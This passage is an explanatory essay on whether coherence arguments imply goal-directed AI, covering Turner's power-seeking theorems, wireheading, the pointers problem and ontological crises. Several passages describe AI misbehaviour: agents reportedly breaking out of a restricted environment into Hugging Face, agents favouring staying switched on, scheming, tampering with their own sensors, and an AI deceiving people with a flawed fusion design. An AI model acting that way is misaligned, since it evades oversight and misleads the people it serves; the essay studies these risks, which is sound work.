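Grace left open where weak goals would come from. In 2026 Yudkowsky offered an answer in the comments on Shah's essay, though he presented it as what the coherence argument had always been about. He argued that if developers put an AI with circular preferences in almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later outcomes, strategies that run in circles will get lower grades, so training will remove them. He thought natural selection similarly explains why animals mostly behave as though they had ranked their desires. He argued that training would also remove a preference for whole histories that contain circular trades, so the possibility of such a preference does not rescue the objection.

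We can see how this works in the household program, which starts each day with an apple and 30 pennies. Suppose it goes round the full circle of trades with probability q, and training scores it by the pennies it has left. Its average score is 30 − 3q. A common training method nudges the program's internal numbers in whichever direction raises the average score. If q depends on a single number θ through q = 1 / (1 + e^−θ), then

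slope of the average score with respect to θ = −3 × q × (1 − q).

At q = 0.5 the slope is −0.75. Moving θ by that amount brings q down to 0.32, and another step of the same kind brings it to 0.20. The slope is negative for every q between 0 and 1, so training always makes the circle less likely, but the slope shrinks as the mistake becomes rare. At q = 0.01 it is only −0.03, and if the trader turns up on one morning in a thousand, every slope is a thousand times smaller. Training is therefore good at removing losses that happen often during training, but does much less about losses the system has never met. Omohundro saw the same weakness in natural selection when he described the bird and the bumper.

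The result also depends on what the score measures. Suppose the scorer adds two pennies' worth of credit for every trade. The three trades now earn 6 and cost 3, so the average score becomes 30 + 3q, and the same method trains the program to go round the circle every morning. In the first case, training removes the circular trades because the scorer counts only the pennies left at the end.

One commenter who replied to Yudkowsky made this point in general terms. The argument for dangerous AI needs two premises, one that outcomes are what matter to the agent and another about what a very competent agent will do *if* outcomes matter to it. Shah's essay shows only that we cannot leave out the first premise. The commenter agreed that training can make that premise true. Developers already reward language models for results that a program can check, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem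 or code that passes its tests. He strongly expected powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but said this is a prediction about how people will build them, which no theorem guarantees.

Yudkowsky also cited a recent incident in which AI agents hacked their way out of a restricted environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He argued that agents whose separate decisions pulled in arbitrary directions would have been too incoherent to do this. The incident is evidence that training can produce systems that steer towards a result through a series of steps. It is much weaker evidence that each system has one consistent ranking of outcomes across tasks, because an agent only needs to be consistent about a given task to succeed at it.

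Much of the rest of the exchange was about the essay's title. Shah had originally written that coherence arguments do not "imply" goal-directed behaviour. In 2021 a reader, Rob Bensinger, pointed out that in ordinary speech "imply" often means "make likely", whereas Shah meant logical implication. The essay is now titled *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, one of several alternatives Bensinger suggested. A critic in the 2026 exchange thought the essay's main point was sound, but that even this title was false and had misled many people. He used "coherence arguments" for a broad class of arguments that includes Yudkowsky's argument from training, and many of those do lead to goal-directed behaviour.

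A defender of the title replied that the term has always referred to arguments that assume an agent is skilfully satisfying its own preferences, whatever they are. If we redefine "doing better" as doing better on some measure of future outcomes, we can derive goal-directedness, but partly by assuming it. The defender's position is stronger, at least in keeping the premises separate, because a forecast about what AI companies will reward can be wrong in ways that an argument about apples and pennies cannot.

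The same two sides disagreed about a pretend stock market in a classroom, whose players don't care how much fake money they end up with and only want the share prices to show their favourite funny numbers. One side argued that such a market would have large, obvious opportunities for profit that nobody takes. The critic answered that these players would soon run out of money, leaving people with coherent strategies to make the remaining trades. This is Grace's third source of pressure, competition, which works even if no individual player becomes more coherent. But it needs at least one player who wants the money, and a rule that players without money must stop trading. For AI systems, the corresponding assumptions are that somebody builds systems that seek resources, and that other systems can't keep operating without those resources.

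Shah's view has moved somewhat towards Yudkowsky's. In a reply to a reviewer of his essay, he said he had once doubted that deep reinforcement learning alone (training large neural networks by reward) would lead to general AI. He had come to think this was more likely, which made him expect powerful systems to be more goal-directed, although he still did not think it was clear that such training leads to goals.

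Training can also reward the gathering of resources in a system that has no concept of them. A commenter on Shah's essay observed that superhuman chess and Go programs never try to shut down other programs to free up memory. Another commenter described how a chess program might learn to do so. Suppose its search uses up the computer's memory early in the game. The operating system may then shut down other programs, which leaves more memory for the search, so the chess program plays better and wins more often. Training would then strengthen the tendency to search widely at the start. The chess program would never represent the other programs or want them gone. This hypothetical case shows that selection for results can produce one of Omohundro's drives without anything like reflection on one's own preferences.

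### Turner's theorems on power-seeking

Grace objected that Shah had argued about possibility when he should have argued about probability. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, proved theorems that quantify this. They concern *reward functions*, which give an agent a reward for each state it is in. Turner proved that for most reward functions, the optimal policy steers towards parts of the future from which the agent can reach more final states, which he calls seeking power. He accepts that some reward functions make it optimal to twitch or do nothing, but most do not.

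A small example shows what "most" means. An agent can go left into room A, or right into a hall with doors to rooms B, C and D. Once in a room it stays there, and the room gives it the same reward at every step. If we draw the four rewards independently from the same distribution, each room is equally likely to be the best, so there is a 3/4 chance that the best room is on the right. We can also show this without probabilities. If we assign any four different numbers to the rooms in all 24 possible orders, the highest number is on the right in 18 of them. With 100 rooms on the right, the highest number would be on the right in 100 out of every 101 orders.

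If room A stands for being switched off, and the other rooms stand for things the agent can do only while it is running, then three quarters of the reward functions favour staying on. This is similar to Omohundro's conclusion about the chess robot, but it doesn't require specifying the robot's goal.

The agent also has to be patient. Suppose room A gives a reward of 0.8 per step, the best room on the right gives 0.9, and the hall gives nothing, so going right delays the reward by one step. Agents in such models usually discount the future, multiplying a reward that comes t steps later by γ^t for some γ below 1. Going right is then better only if 0.9 × γ is greater than 0.8, so γ must be above about 0.89. Turner's result holds in the limit as γ approaches 1, where a delay of a step or two makes no difference.

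As with Shah's construction, the result depends on what the rewards attach to. Suppose room A contains three buttons that do nothing, and an agent that goes left must press one of them, just as an agent that goes right must choose one of three doors. If the rewards attach to final rooms, 3/4 of the reward functions still favour going right. But if they attach to whole histories, only half do, because each side now has three possible histories. The theorems therefore do not show that most utility functions lead to power-seeking regardless of what the rewards attach to. Like Yudkowsky's argument, they need something to make the agent care about states.

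Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had earlier reached a related result without counting reward functions. They assumed that extra resources would let the agent achieve strictly more utility. Under that assumption, an optimal agent will use up the resources in any region whose fate it doesn't care about, even if people live there. Their theorem doesn't apply to the twitching robot, because extra resources are of no use to it. Turner's theorems do cover the robot, but its reward function counts as unusual.

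Turner has also suggested that goal-directedness arises more naturally from coherence about resources than from coherence about outcomes in general. In a strategy game, players can build and destroy units and buildings, so over long periods each side's total resources matter most. This fits the classroom market and Grace's remark that competition probably pushes agents to consistently value whatever they need to survive. It also suggests a narrower prediction than full expected utility maximisation, in which a system might never waste money or computing power but remain quite inconsistent about everything else.

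Applying the theorems to real AI systems requires further assumptions. An optimal policy gets the highest reward that the environment allows, and no training method guarantees that. Developers also don't draw reward functions at random. Turner acknowledged this possible objection in the comments on Shah's essay. He answered that the theorems extend to any way of drawing reward functions, except that we no longer know in advance which final states will be favoured. This exception is large, because if a designer always gives the highest reward to room A, the optimal agent will go left every time. At that point Turner thought the objection didn't matter much, because we could still learn a lot from the results about the pressures that optimisation creates.

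Turner was later much more sceptical about inferring what trained systems will do from counts of possible goals. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he discusses "counting arguments" for the claim that an AI will scheme, meaning that it will pretend to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. According to these arguments, training will probably produce a goal that leads to scheming, because many more goals would lead to it than would not. Turner concludes that they provide roughly no evidence that language models trained on text and then on human feedback will become dangerous. He is not arguing that alignment is easy. He disputes the idea that AIs will end up with such goals even if nobody trains them to achieve goals, and his criticism leaves open what happens when developers do.

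## Whether preferences are patterns in behaviour or states inside the agent

Grace's argument that incoherent agents tend to reform depends on the claim that an agent's preferences can conflict even when some utility function fits everything it does. Commenting on her essay in 2021, Ngo said he didn't know what claims like this meant and doubted that anyone else did, though he didn't think they were false.

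### Ngo's dilemma

The claim that an agent maximises expected utility can mean that some utility function fits its behaviour, or that its choices result from utilities inside it. Ngo argued that neither reading supports Grace's argument. If we infer preferences from behaviour, Shah's construction gives every agent a utility function that it maximises perfectly, so no agent has any incoherence to correct. If preferences are internal, someone has to specify which internal features count as preferences. Grace comes closest to doing so in a footnote, where she suggests that some aspect of an agent's workings counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes over others across a range of circumstances. Ngo objected that this still defines preferences by behaviour, so Shah's criticism applies. He was sympathetic, because he thought nobody yet knew enough about cognitive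 science to do better.

Ngo is only partly right about the footnote. Grace's test uses behaviour to identify a part of the agent, and that part is the preference, just as doctors may identify a virus by its symptoms without thinking that the virus is a pattern in the symptoms. But the test is too broad. If a mechanism makes a robot repeat the same twitches wherever we put it, that mechanism also tends to bring about one outcome, a robot that has twitched in that way. To exclude this mechanism, we would need a rule for which outcomes count, and the footnote doesn't include one.

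### The parked cars

Grace's main argument for internal preferences is an example of two parked cars, one with a contented couple inside and one with a couple who can't agree whether to go to the mountain or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the difference inside helps us predict which will drive off.

Someone who thinks preferences are patterns in behaviour can reply that the cars differ in what they *would* do. If a landslide closed the road to the mountain, the arguing couple would probably drive to the sea, and the contented couple would stay where they were. The example therefore counts against defining preferences by what an agent has done so far, but not against defining them by everything it would do. But nobody could list everything each car would do without first learning about the argument.

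The example is also easier than the cases we care about, because the parts of the car are people, and we already know that people want things. Grace says that a single agent likewise contains physical mechanisms that can be in conflict. But a car's brake and accelerator work against each other, and nobody thinks the car has conflicting preferences, so we still need to know what makes a mechanism a preference.

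### Behaviourism and mentalism

Economists have a similar dispute about people. *Behaviourists* hold that preferences and beliefs are only redescriptions of what people do, while *mentalists* hold that they are real states that explain it. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) defends mentalism against Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 2008 case for "mindless economics". Gul and Pesendorfer argued that economists should test their theories only against people's choices, and that two theories that predict the same choices are really the same theory.

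Dietrich and List answer that the second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a theory can be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. An economist could accept choices as the only evidence and still think they are evidence of something else, as the economists' own term "revealed preference" suggests.

Dietrich and List's positive argument starts from ordinary scientific practice. Physicists believe in electrons because their best theories refer to them, though nobody can observe one directly. The best theories of economic choice refer to preferences and beliefs, so unless we doubt those theories, we should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs are real too. Dietrich and List treat playing a certain role as a sign of a mental state. Preferences motivate actions, and beliefs represent the world.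 They do not think this commits anyone to replacing psychology with a theory of brain processes.

The dispute matters in practice when different states would explain the same choices. In another version of Sen's story about the polite guest, he takes the medium apple when there are three sizes, but the small one when the large apple is gone. No ranking of the apples alone fits these choices. The guest might have a complicated ranking of apples together with whatever else is on the plate, or he might want a big apple but follow a rule of politeness. If the host mentions that she can't stand apples, a guest who was leaving the bigger apple for her will probably take the largest one, but we have no reason to expect a guest with the complicated ranking to choose differently.

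Dietrich and List's argument supports attributing preferences only to agents whose behaviour is best explained by preferences. Preferences may well best explain what people do, but whether they would best explain what a future AI system does is the question in dispute. If the best theory of the twitching robot is that a random number generator drives its motors, the argument gives no reason to think the robot has preferences. Dietrich and List also say it is an empirical question whether the best theory of someone's choices describes them as maximising anything. An agent could therefore have real preferences without having a utility function.

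### Fitting a utility function and having one

If an agent's preferences obey the axioms, a representation theorem guarantees that some utility function fits those preferences. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that this tells us little about the agent's state of mind. Similarly, we could describe a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller even though it isn't one.

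In one thought experiment, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, and his choices keep Irene Adler safe. A blow to the head then gives him all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty without changing how he is disposed to choose. He now wants to put Adler in danger and is confident that he knows how, yet he goes on protecting her. A representation theorem derives utilities from choices, so it still assigns him the old utilities, which no longer describe what he wants. The objection that no mind could work like this relies on a further claim about how desires produce choices, which the theorem doesn't supply.

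Meacham and Weisberg pose a dilemma much like Ngo's for anyone who claims that the utilities in the theorem are a person's actual desires. If this is a factual claim, the evidence is against it. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but not to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295, although they would save $10 either way. We could defend the claim by supposing that these shoppers get a special satisfaction from a large percentage discount. But if utility includes every impulse and habit that affects a choice, it is just whatever in a person's choices their beliefs don't explain. People then maximise utility by definition, and we can never criticise them for failing to.

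For example, suppose Jones expects that drinking the glass of old whisky in front of him would satisfy his desires better than anything else he could do, but he pours it down the sink. He is acting against his own desires. However, a puritan who maximises expected utility could make the same choice, so on the behavioural reading there is nothing wrong with it.

The same difficulty affects the claim that advanced agents will maximise expected utility (line 3 in the chain of premises). On the internal reading, the claim would be very informative about such agents, but representation theorems don't support it. The behavioural reading is enough for predicting what a system does, as Bales says, if we already know how the system would choose in every situation that matters. Usually we know only how it chose in some tests, and to predict its other choices we need some idea of what produces them.

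Even when an agent's preferences obey every axiom, different internal numbers could produce them. Take the bag that holds a pear with probability 0.8 and otherwise a quince, where a pear has a utility of 0.7 and a quince has 0. One program stores 0.8 and 0.2, multiplies each by the utility of the fruit, and gets 0.56. Meacham and Weisberg describe a different scale for confidence, on which a probability p (below 1) becomes

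1 / (1 − p) − 2.

On this scale, a second program would store 3 for the pear and −0.75 for the quince. It turns each stored number c into (c + 1) / (c + 2), which gives 4/5 and 1/5, and then multiplies by the utilities. It always makes the same choices as the first program, but the numbers it stores are not probabilities, since one is negative.

We might think the two programs have the same beliefs in different units, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. The philosopher Lyle Zynda took a similar view in 2000, proposing that the only real features of an agent's beliefs are those shared by every numerical description that fits its preferences. On this view, it can be a fact that someone thinks rain is more likely than snow, but not that they think it is *much* more likely.

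Meacham and Weisberg think that treating preferences only as patterns in behaviour leaves out too much. You would hardly hesitate between staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 and staking it on George W. Bush being an alien, but you might have to think about whether to stake it on Bush or Dick Cheney being an alien. The size of the difference in your confidence seems to explain why you hesitate in one case and not the other. With a program, we can also look at which numbers it stores and what it does with them.

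### Starting from utilities

These problems arise because the standard approach starts with preferences and constructs utilities from them. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, instead takes an agent's probabilities and utilities as given and works out what the agent ought to prefer. He starts with cases in which one option dominates another, adds cases in which the agent ought to be indifferent, and combines the two.

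Suppose a fair coin decides the result of each of these bets:

| Bet | Utility on heads | Utility on tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 1 |

Neither A nor B dominates the other. But C is B with its results swapped, and heads and tails are equally likely, so the agent ought to be indifferent between B and C. A dominates C, so the agent ought to prefer A to B.

With further assumptions, Easwaran recovers all the preferences that expected utility theory recommends. He can also prove that they are consistent, instead of assuming it through the usual axioms. On Easwaran's approach, Jones is making a mistake, because Jones's utilities come before his choices and his choices ought to follow from them. Grace needs a view like this to say that an agent acts against its own preferences. But Easwaran doesn't say what it takes for an agent to have utilities, which is what Ngo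 was asking.

### What would count as finding a preference

Ngo's question is easier to study in software than in people, because we can inspect a program and change it. For example, three programs might make the same choices between apples, pears and quinces.

| What the program stores | What happens if we change one entry |
|---|---|
| A number for each fruit: apple 1, pear 0.7, quince 0 | A fruit may move up or down the ranking, but the ranking never becomes circular |
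| Three comparisons: apple over pear, pear over quince, apple over quince | Reversing the last comparison makes the preferences circular |
| An answer to every offer after every possible history | The program gives a different answer after one history |

An internal preference might be an explicitly stored utility function. To establish that a program has one, we would have to show that it uses the stored numbers to compare the results it expects from its actions, and that raising the number for pears makes it choose pears in cases where it used to refuse them. Labelling a list of numbers "utility" isn't enough, because the rest of the program might ignore the list. Only the first program could pass this test, although the same numbers fit the behaviour of all three.

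Money-pump arguments would mostly not apply to a program that chooses between fruits by the numbers it assigns them, because no set of numbers can rank three fruits in a circle. Grace notes that an incoherent agent's preferences can't be consistent numerical values assigned to everything, because those would already be coherent. The program could still lose money if its probabilities were inconsistent or its arithmetic was wrong.

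As Shah concedes, a system that maximises a stored utility function would usually be goal-directed, because stored functions have to be fairly simple. Premise 4 is therefore roughly right for such systems. But coherence arguments don't show that advanced systems will contain a stored utility function. We would have to learn that from how people build them or from looking inside them.

We could instead say that an agent's preferences are the ones in the best interpretation of it, meaning the set of beliefs and desires that makes most sense of its choices, reports and internal workings taken together. On this view, all three programs might prefer apples to pears, if saying so helps us predict them.

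It is harder to say whether coherence arguments would apply to preferences of this kind, because interpreters usually try to make an agent's behaviour look reasonable. Dietrich and List say that calling the polite guest irrational would be a bad explanation because it violates the principle of charity. An interpreter who applied this principle without limit would always find some coherent set of preferences, as Shah did for the robot, so no behaviour would count as incoherent.

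Penalising complicated interpretations helps, but only with enough evidence. Grace's gym assistant ended up paying $6 a week for less than it first got for $5. It might have inconsistent preferences about money and memberships, or it might prefer talking to the gym's sales program to ending the conversation. Both explanations are short, and three transactions aren't enough evidence to choose between them. We could test the second by offering the assistant a chance to keep talking without buying anything.

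The most promising candidate for a preference is a state that plays the causal role of wanting. Suppose a state in the household program sends the program to the stall because the program expects to find apples there. If the program learns that the stall is shut, the same state sends it to the supermarket, and if we delete the state, the program stops looking for apples anywhere. Such a state need not be a number or be stored in one place. By this test a brake is not a preference, because it has no other way to stop the car when its cable snaps. The comparisons in the second program would pass if the program used them to plan in this way. The answers in the third program would fail, because each affects only what the program does after one history.

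Coherence arguments apply most naturally to states like these, because an agent can have several of them and they may conflict. If one state makes the gym assistant seek better memberships and another makes it save its owner's money, paying more for a worse membership is a loss by both standards. Grace accepts that the arguments may not apply to something whose only preferences are tendencies to behave in certain ways. If we edited the third program's answers so that it traded in circles, it would lose pennies, but only its owner would have a reason to mind.

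This gives Ngo part of what he asked for, since we now know what to look for and can test for it by changing the program as well as watching it. We still don't know what the state is about. A program that goes to the stall and then to the supermarket may want apples, or it may want to tick the entry "apple" on its own stock list. To find out, we could let it tick the entry without going shopping.

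## Utilities over the concepts in an agent's own world model

A program might try to get apples or only a tick on its stock list, depending on what its utility function is defined over. One proposal is to define an agent's utility function over the variables in the agent's own world model, so that "apple" in the utility function means whatever it means in the model.

### The proposal

Suppose the household program has a camera in the pantry. It observes the camera's images, but it has to infer how many apples are on the shelf, whether they are ripe, and whether the stall will open tomorrow. These inferred quantities are latent variables. Write Z for all of them together and z for one complete setting of them. The world model gives a probability for each setting if the program takes action a after observing o, and the program chooses the action with the highest

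EU(a) = Σ P(z | o, a) × u(z), summing over all settings z.

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) uses an agent like this as a simplified picture of a person. People also care mostly about latent variables. Nobody sees another person's happiness directly, and even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

This claim is stronger than saying that some utility function fits the program's behaviour. For example, if Z contains only the fruit and pennies the program will have at the end of the day, u cannot depend on the order of its trades. But the restriction helps only if we know which variables the model contains. If we can invent variables, we can give the twitching robot one for "twitched correctly" and call it a maximiser again.

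### Valuing apples and valuing the belief in apples

The program uses its estimates of Z to choose, but it need not value the estimates themselves. Suppose its image software reports 98% confidence that apples are present whenever it sees them, even in a photograph, and 5% when it sees an empty shelf. The program can go to the stall, where it has a 90% chance of getting apples, or tape a photograph of apples over the camera.

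| Plan | Chance of apples | Average confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the stall | 0.90 | 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.887 |
| Tape up the photograph | 0 | 0.98 |

If u is 1 when there are apples on the shelf and 0 when there aren't, the program goes to the stall. During planning, its world model predicts that taping up a photograph would put no apples on the shelf, even though its software would later report apples there. The program tapes up the photograph if u is instead its later confidence that there are apples.

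The two utility functions rank plans differently only because the program can corrupt its later estimates. If it remembered the photograph and updated its beliefs correctly, the average of its later estimates would equal its current estimate for the same plan, so both functions would rank the plans the same way. If a program can forget evidence or tamper with its software, fooling itself may be the easiest way to become confident.

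This is a form of *wireheading*, in which an agent interferes with the signal that measures its performance. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, calls this the easy problem of wireheading, because an agent can avoid it by judging each plan with its current utility function. He thinks it is harder to stop an AI from wireheading humans. An AI that tries to satisfy human values, but is still uncertain what they are, has a reason to change people so that their values are easier to satisfy.

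An AI can also exploit people's estimates without changing their values. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds, mostly from news reports, and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if they notice mass graves in the pictures. The AI may conclude that they want mass killings to stay out of the news.

We could have the AI describe its possible actions and ask people to rank those instead. But this works only if people can predict what the actions will lead to, and if the actions fit into their models of the world. Someone in the Middle Ages, for example, had no place in their model for genetic engineering.

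### The pointers problem

Wentworth's puzzle comes from two claims that both seem true. People want things to actually be good, not just to look good to them. But people had values before anyone knew about quantum fields, so their values do not take complete physical descriptions of the world as inputs. If the inputs are variables in a person's model, we need to know what those variables refer to outside it. Wentworth calls this the *pointers problem*. The problem is to say which functions of which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a given agent's model, and what "correspond" means.

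A latent variable in an agent's world model may correspond to nothing in the world. For example, someone may want ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, even though ghosts probably don't exist. Other variables seem to refer to something. Trees form a pattern that repeats in many places, and even an alien with a very different model could notice that it can learn about other trees by examining one.

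The agent may also never compute the variable. Suppose u is a sum, f(Z₁) + f(Z₂) + f(Z₃) + …, with one term for each person's happiness. To choose between two actions that affect only the third person, the agent only has to compare the two values of f(Z₃). We can therefore value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about them. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory goes further by assigning values to propositions, so it doesn't need complete settings of all the variables.

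Finally, the available data may not settle the variable's value. You may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to have had a happy life, and never find out whether they did. In a later comment, Wentworth imagined paying someone to etch our names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. We would care whether they did it, but if they removed the plaque just before launch, we might never know.

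These possibilities limit what we can learn about an agent's values from its behaviour. Choices depend on the agent's estimates, and only on variables that the choices affect. If nothing you do will ever affect a distant stranger, your choices cannot show how much you value that stranger's happiness. Demski also cites Stuart Armstrong's result that even a preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem of inferring values from behaviour. An explanation with exactly the opposite values and a different account of the person's irrationality can be just as simple.

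An AI that wants to help someone may therefore make bad predictions if it uses that person's world model, but if it uses its own, that model may lack the variables that the person's utility function depends on.

### Whether the AI should translate

Several readers thought the ghost example posed no real problem. One pointed out that we can want ghosts to be happy *if they exist*, even while believing that they don't. If there are no ghosts, we don't need to do anything to satisfy that preference. Demski therefore proposes a harder version, in which you explain nearly all your values, including honesty and not murdering relatives, by the need to keep your ancestors' ghosts happy. If you then learn that there are no ghosts, you might keep those values without the explanation, or drop them and keep valuing only things like physical pleasure and beauty. You might also try to work out which of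 them you would have held anyway. You would eventually do something, but you might not trust your first reaction.

Another commenter replied that most of a person's values probably don't depend on the ghost variable, even if the person says they do. Someone who protects their family "for the ghosts" would most likely go on protecting their family. The values that survive would then depend on which variables the person's decisions actually use, and the person may not know which ones those are.

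Demski's main example is depression. People talk about it as one hidden condition that causes a set of symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose people could understand only the first description and an AI used only the second. The AI might know very well how to treat each problem but have no variable for the single condition people wanted to eliminate.

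Statisticians have long warned against treating latent variables as more than a convenience. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's 1984 comment that they contain nothing beyond the observed variables and the assumptions of the model. "Verbal ability", for instance, is shorthand for the correlations between certain tests. An agent may introduce a latent variable because it makes prediction easier and then come to value particular settings of it.

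Wentworth treats the problem as translating between the two models. Demski thinks this is close but not quite right, because there may be no good translation and a translation is not exactly what the person should want. They should want the AI's estimate of depression to track the truth, as they themselves understand it. They could come to trust that estimate more than their own, just as they might trust a brilliant psychiatrist to judge how depressed someone is. It is not enough for the AI's estimate to match the person's, because the AI could achieve that by misleading them.

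In the comments on *The Pointers Problem*, Demski also argued that an AI should adopt a person's starting beliefs along with their utility function. We would not trust the plans of an AI that believed the moon was made of blue cheese, even if it had exactly our utility function. If we had good reason to trust an AI's model, another AI that reasoned from our starting beliefs would come to trust it too. Demski meant only the beliefs people would endorse on reflection. Wentworth replied that he still expected to find a general way of matching variables between models, as long as the method could report an error when there was no match.

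Ngo made a different objection, that an advanced AI would understand what we mean by English words, so we could find the right variables in its model by describing them. Wentworth answered that understanding isn't enough. Suppose we train an AI to get us to press a button, and promise to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what we want and still give us a design with side effects that we won't notice until after we press the button.

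Ngo regarded motivation as a separate problem from understanding. An alien could talk to us until it understood human happiness perfectly and still not care about it. Language models now understand most everyday requests, which is good evidence that they represent many of our concepts in some form. But it is not evidence that training makes them pursue those concepts, or that they would extend them to new cases as we would.

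### Carrying a utility function into a new model

The same problem arises within a single agent when it learns that its model is wrong. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its utility function no longer refers to anything. He calls this an *ontological crisis*.

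An agent could avoid such crises by valuing only its own sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever model it adopts. De Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent usually want it to change the world, and an agent that values a reward signal may try to manipulate that signal. Instead, he looks for a way to translate the old utility function into the new model.

1. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. For every action, it gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. It also gives the probability of each sensory input in each state.
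2. A map φ turns each state of the new model into a set of probabilities over the old states. A second map, which we can call ψ, goes the other way.
3. If the maps are good, each model can stand in for the other. We can translate a new state into old terms with φ, use the old model to predict what an action will do, and translate the answer back with ψ. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and for predictions of sensory inputs.
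4. We add up all the mismatches and adjust φ and ψ to make the total as small as possible. To measure each mismatch, de Blanc uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows how badly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes drawn from another.
5. The utility of a new state s is then the average utility of the old states t that it might correspond to:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t).

de Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten computer searches gave the map in the table. The last column is a variation, and shows what would happen if the agent had instead wanted to stand on the third of the four squares.

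| New square | Old square it corresponds to | Utility if the goal was old square 4 | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the method gives the obvious answer. For the other goal, it treats the middle square as half of what the agent wanted, so two minutes there are worth about as much as one minute on square 4. This is reasonable if the agent liked being roughly in that part of the corridor, but not if it wanted to be exactly one step from the end, and the old model did not distinguish between these wishes.

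de Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, it assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors, and it takes too much computation for large models. There is a further difficulty, because the method uses only the structure of the two models. Suppose an agent values its grandmother's ring but not a perfect copy, and nothing the agent could do would tell them apart. A map that swaps the ring and the copy scores exactly as well as one that doesn't, so the method could transfer all the value to the copy.

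Another option is to prepare for new models before the agent encounters them. De Blanc suggests that a programmer could define utility in one simple model and prepare translations to all the other models before switching the agent on. A reviewer of Wentworth's essay proposed something similar for agents that learn. The agent has one fixed, coarse model on which its utility function is defined, and every hypothesis it considers comes with a map back to that model. The utility function then stays defined under every hypothesis, but someone still has to supply the maps.

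### Counting diamonds

Suppose an agent wants as many diamonds as possible. In its first model, "diamond" is simply a kind of stone. It then learns chemistry and describes stones by how their atoms are arranged. In every diamond it has met, each carbon atom is joined to four others and the crystal has a cubic pattern. Now it finds out that carbon can also form a hexagonal crystal, in which each atom still has four neighbours. The agent can choose between two plans:

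- Plan 1 yields 100 cubic stones.
- Plan 2 yields 80 cubic stones and 50 hexagonal ones.

The agent could translate "diamond" as "carbon crystal in which each atom is joined to four others", or it could add the requirement that the crystal be cubic. Both translations correctly classify every stone the agent has seen, but they rank the plans in opposite order.

| Translation | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
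| Four neighbours | 100 | 80 + 50 = 130 |
| Four neighbours and a cubic pattern | 100 | 80 |

More data about the stones would not help, because the agent already knows everything relevant about both kinds. It could count each hexagonal stone as a fraction w of a diamond. Plan 2 is then worth 80 + 50w, which is more than 100 if w is above 0.4. A map like de Blanc's might set w to 0.5, which favours plan 2 by 105 to 100. Setting w is a decision about how much to value hexagonal stones, not an estimate of the probability that they are "really" diamonds, and the agent's old preferences did not include that decision.

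Coherence arguments don't determine which w the agent should choose, because it can maximise expected utility perfectly with any of them. They do give it a reason not to keep changing its choice. Suppose it starts with plan 1, adopts the first translation and gives up one cubic stone to switch to plan 2. It then adopts the second translation and gives up another cubic stone to switch back. It ends up with 98 cubic stones instead of 100, which is worse on both translations. Omohundro's ideal system, which foresees revisions to its concepts, would avoid this loss by deciding in advance how to extend them, and it could choose either translation.

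### Concepts that different models would share

The problem would be less serious if different agents tended to form the same concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out when one agent can be sure that a concept in its own model is also in another agent's model. It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's latent variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions.

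- **Mediation.** Once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** We can work out Λ from either part alone: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. We can estimate it very accurately from any reasonably large region of the gas. Once we know it, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region give us almost no information about those in a distant region.

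The main theorem assumes that Bob's latent variable also satisfies mediation, meaning that it fully explains any connection between X₁ and X₂. Under that assumption, Alice can guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

A natural latent is enough because, once the value of Bob's variable is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But both of these equal Λ, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary. So Bob's variable determines Λ. For the converse, Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, since once we know X₁ there is nothing more to learn about it. He could also use X₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so Λ must be a function of X₁ and of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

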